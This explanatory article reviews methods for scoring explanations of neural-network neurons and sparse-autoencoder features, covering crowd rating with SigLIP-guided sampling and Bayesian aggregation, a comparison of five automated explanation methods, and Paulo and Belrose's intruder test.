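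Using SigLIP to guide importance sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The reduction depended on how well SigLIP recognised the concept. With 180 images and near-perfect recognition, the average error in the estimated correlation fell from 68 per cent to 9 per cent. When SigLIP did little better than chance, importance sampling was about as accurate as uniform sampling.

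### One rating in four is wrong

To measure how often raters made mistakes, the researchers had nine people label each of 600 images for each of ten neurons, using concepts for which the image collection has its own labels. The raters were in the United States and had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate above 98 per cent. They disagreed with the collection's labels about 23 per cent of the time.

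That error rate would ruin an estimate for a rare concept. If 50 images in 50,000 contain it, a single rater would correctly mark about 38 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. Taking the majority vote of three independent raters only reduces the error rate to 13 per cent.

The researchers combined the ratings using Bayes' rule instead. If π is the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked, η is the error rate, and y of m raters say yes, then

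odds that the concept is present = π/(1 − π) × ((1 − η)/η)^(2y − m)

With η at 0.23, each yes vote multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 3.35, and each no vote divides them by 3.35. The researchers used a starting probability of 5 per cent when they relied on people alone. Two yes votes out of three raise that only to 15 per cent, whereas a majority vote would treat the concept as present. Three yes votes out of three raise it to 66 per cent.

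They also tried taking the starting probability from SigLIP. If SigLIP gives 50 per cent, two yes votes out of three raise it to 77 per cent. If SigLIP gives 1 per cent, even three yes votes raise it only to 27 per cent. A confident SigLIP estimate can therefore outweigh a unanimous panel. This is reasonable if SigLIP is usually right, but the result is no longer a purely human judgement.

Bayesian aggregation cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3, and the two techniques together cut the cost by a factor of about 40. The main study covered 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image. At 0.4 cents per rating, the ratings cost $2.16 per pair, or $2,160 in total. The researchers estimate that reaching the same accuracy with uniform sampling and majority voting would have cost about $90,000.

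These estimates depend heavily on the error rate. In the 2025 version of the study, Oikarinen and colleagues put it at 13 per cent, based on five neurons with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard", and estimated that their methods cut costs by a factor of about 150. When they used ten neurons, they got the higher error rate and the smaller saving. Explanations of hidden neurons are often vaguer than "lizard", so the real error rate may be higher still.

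The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently and are equally likely to be wrong about any image, but they agreed more than this assumption allows. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement between several raters, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the assumption held, kappa could not exceed (1 − 2 × 0.23)², or 0.29, but it was 0.40 on the ten neurons. Raters evidently tended to make the same mistakes, so extra raters help less. This was probably because some images were ambiguous or had wrong labels in the collection. The researchers tried a formula that lets the error rate vary between images, but it did slightly worse.

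In the main study, agreement between raters was low, with a kappa of 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other. Careless rating probably explains part of this, but some explanations were also too vague to match to images, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity". When three of the researchers labelled images for the ten test neurons, kappa was 0.77, so careful raters can agree well when the concepts are clear.

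### Linear Explanations first

The main study compared five automated methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B-16. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here the researchers limited it to one concept so that its explanations were as simple as the other methods'. INVERT picks from the labels in an image collection. The table shows each method's average correlation over the two networks. For "crowd alone", SigLIP helped choose the images but not interpret the ratings.

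| Method | Crowd alone | Crowd and SigLIP | SigLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 | 0.269 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 | 0.188 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.085 | 0.104 | 0.129 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 | 0.161 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 | 0.145 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but the size of its lead depends on whether the score uses SigLIP. This version of the method uses SigLIP's labels to find the concept that best predicts a neuron's activations, so a score that also relies on SigLIP is likely to favour it. When only the crowd's judgments were counted, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was 0.016 and was not statistically significant for either network. Its lead over MAIA was significant for both.

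SigLIP also affected the order of the other methods. With SigLIP, the crowd's ranking matched SigLIP's. Without it, Describe-and-Dissect rose from last place to third, although the differences between third, fourth and fifth place are small.

A test without raters supports the ranking. The researchers used the explanations from every method except MAIA to find neurons that could recognise new image classes, much as Bai and colleagues had done. Linear Explanations found the best neurons on all three image collections, though it beat CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001 on one of them.

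Two of the researchers invented both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, and Describe-and-Dissect comes from the same group. This matters less than it would if raters had compared explanations directly, because they only said whether an image contained a concept. They didn't know how strongly the neuron responded, so they could hardly have favoured one method on purpose.

Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did best because it was the only method designed to predict activations over their whole range. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect focus on the strongest activations, so their explanations tend to be too specific, and their quality varies more from neuron to neuron. Raters who see only top exemplars would mostly miss these faults.

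All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activations. Rater mistakes lower the crowd's correlations, but SigLIP's are not much higher. Many of the ResNet neurons are polysemantic, including one that activates on both trains and invertebrates. Some neurons in the other network are much easier to describe, such as one that seems to activate only on Alpine ibex and mountain goats. Explanations of the clearest neurons scored above 0.5.

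The study has no human-written explanations, so it can't show whether people would have beaten these methods, but its procedure would work just as well for scoring human explanations. At the same price, scoring all three crowd-written descriptions of each of 100 MILAN neurons would cost about $650. This would compare people with programs on the neurons' behaviour instead of on similarity of wording.

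### When a model can replace the crowd

On the ten test neurons, SigLIP's estimates without any raters had about 15 per cent more error than the combination of crowd ratings and SigLIP used in the main study. They were about as accurate as 800 ratings per explanation from people alone, or 100 ratings combined with SigLIP's estimates.

The main study bought 540 ratings per explanation. With that many ratings, people alone would have been slightly less accurate than SigLIP alone, which costs almost nothing to run. Adding human ratings to SigLIP still reduced the error, but beyond about 1,000 ratings per explanation, human ratings alone were more accurate than the combination. The researchers still call human evaluation the gold standard, but their figures support this only at a spending level of at least $4 per explanation.

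This comparison probably favors SigLIP. The correct answers came from the names of ordinary classes and categories of objects, which SigLIP handles well. It might do much worse on a neuron like the one that a MILAN worker described as "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The test could not include such patterns because nobody has labels for them.

Crowd workers may also have trouble with unusual concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that their raters are not experts, so a study like theirs "might favor simpler descriptions over more complex concepts requiring domain knowledge". A rater who has never heard of an ibex can't say which pictures show one, so the explanation "ibex" will get a lower score. Statistical methods can reduce the effect of careless mistakes but can't supply missing knowledge, and the researchers suggest hiring specialists where such knowledge matters. The same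 bias would lower the scores of a human expert whose explanations were more technical than a program's.

### Spotting the intruder

Every score discussed so far depends on an explanation, so a low score may be due to the feature, the writer or the scorer. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) evaluate features without one. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell activating texts from others, even if that person can't describe the difference.

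Their intruder test adapts an older test in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. A person or a model sees five excerpts of 32 tokens each and tries to pick the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it to a similar degree. The activating tokens are highlighted in those four, and about the same number of random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. If the highlights in four excerpts fall on "Tuesday", "Friday", "Monday" and "Sunday" and those in the fifth on "of", the fifth is the intruder. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

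Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They saw about 10 to 20 sets of excerpts for each feature. Their average accuracy was 65 per cent, and 78 per cent when the excerpts came from the top tenth of the activation range. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven.

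Models generally did worse than people. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the five tested, averaged 27 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The paper doesn't give averages for the others, but it reports that people mostly found features more interpretable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well match people.

The people also had the advantages of having designed the test and being able to remember a feature from one set of excerpts to the next, which the models could not do. Paulo and Belrose shuffled the features to limit the effect of memory, but someone who sees the same feature 15 times is likely to recognise it eventually.

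Claude's scores still predicted which features people would find easy, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between its scores and the human ones. With so few sets of excerpts per feature, the human scores contain a lot of random variation, which would probably keep the correlation below about 0.9 even if Claude's true ranking were identical to the human one. Claude is therefore a good substitute for people for ranking features, but its scores would understate how many features people can understand.

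Two people agreed about as closely, with a correlation of 0.87 on 40 features. They saw only three to five sets of excerpts for each feature, so this figure is uncertain. Claude's correlations with the two people were 0.86 and 0.69, so agreement with people can depend on which person takes the test.

The older scores, fuzzing and detection, predicted human performance on the intruder test less well, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.50 across the 56 features. Fuzzing may have done better than detection partly because it highlights tokens, as the intruder test does. Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the reader with a small encoder that measures whether activating texts resemble each other more than they resemble other texts. This is much faster, but its correlation with human performance was only 0.48, probably because the encoder gives little weight to the highlighted tokens.

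The intruder test, like detection with random texts, requires only a rough idea of what a feature responds to, because the intruder usually activates some unrelated feature. The random highlights may also reveal which text is the intruder. Texts that activate similar features made detection harder, and using them as intruders would probably make this test harder too.

Paulo and Belrose tried one harder version, in which all five excerpts activate the feature, but one more or less strongly than the others. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weakly activating excerpt among four strong ones 51 per cent of the time. If the feature meant the same thing at every strength, the excerpts should have been hard to tell apart. When the four matching excerpts were weak, Llama did no better than chance, which fits Parkhamchuk and Payne's finding that weaker activations are less consistent.

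The intruder test could also help show whether low scores come from the features or the explanations. If people can't find the intruder when shown four activating texts, there is little reason to expect anyone to explain the feature well. If they find it easily but an expert's explanation scores 58 per cent on detection, the problem is more likely to be the wording or the scorer. One person would have to give 270 answers to complete the test for the 27 Gemma features that Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts explained, with ten sets of excerpts per feature.
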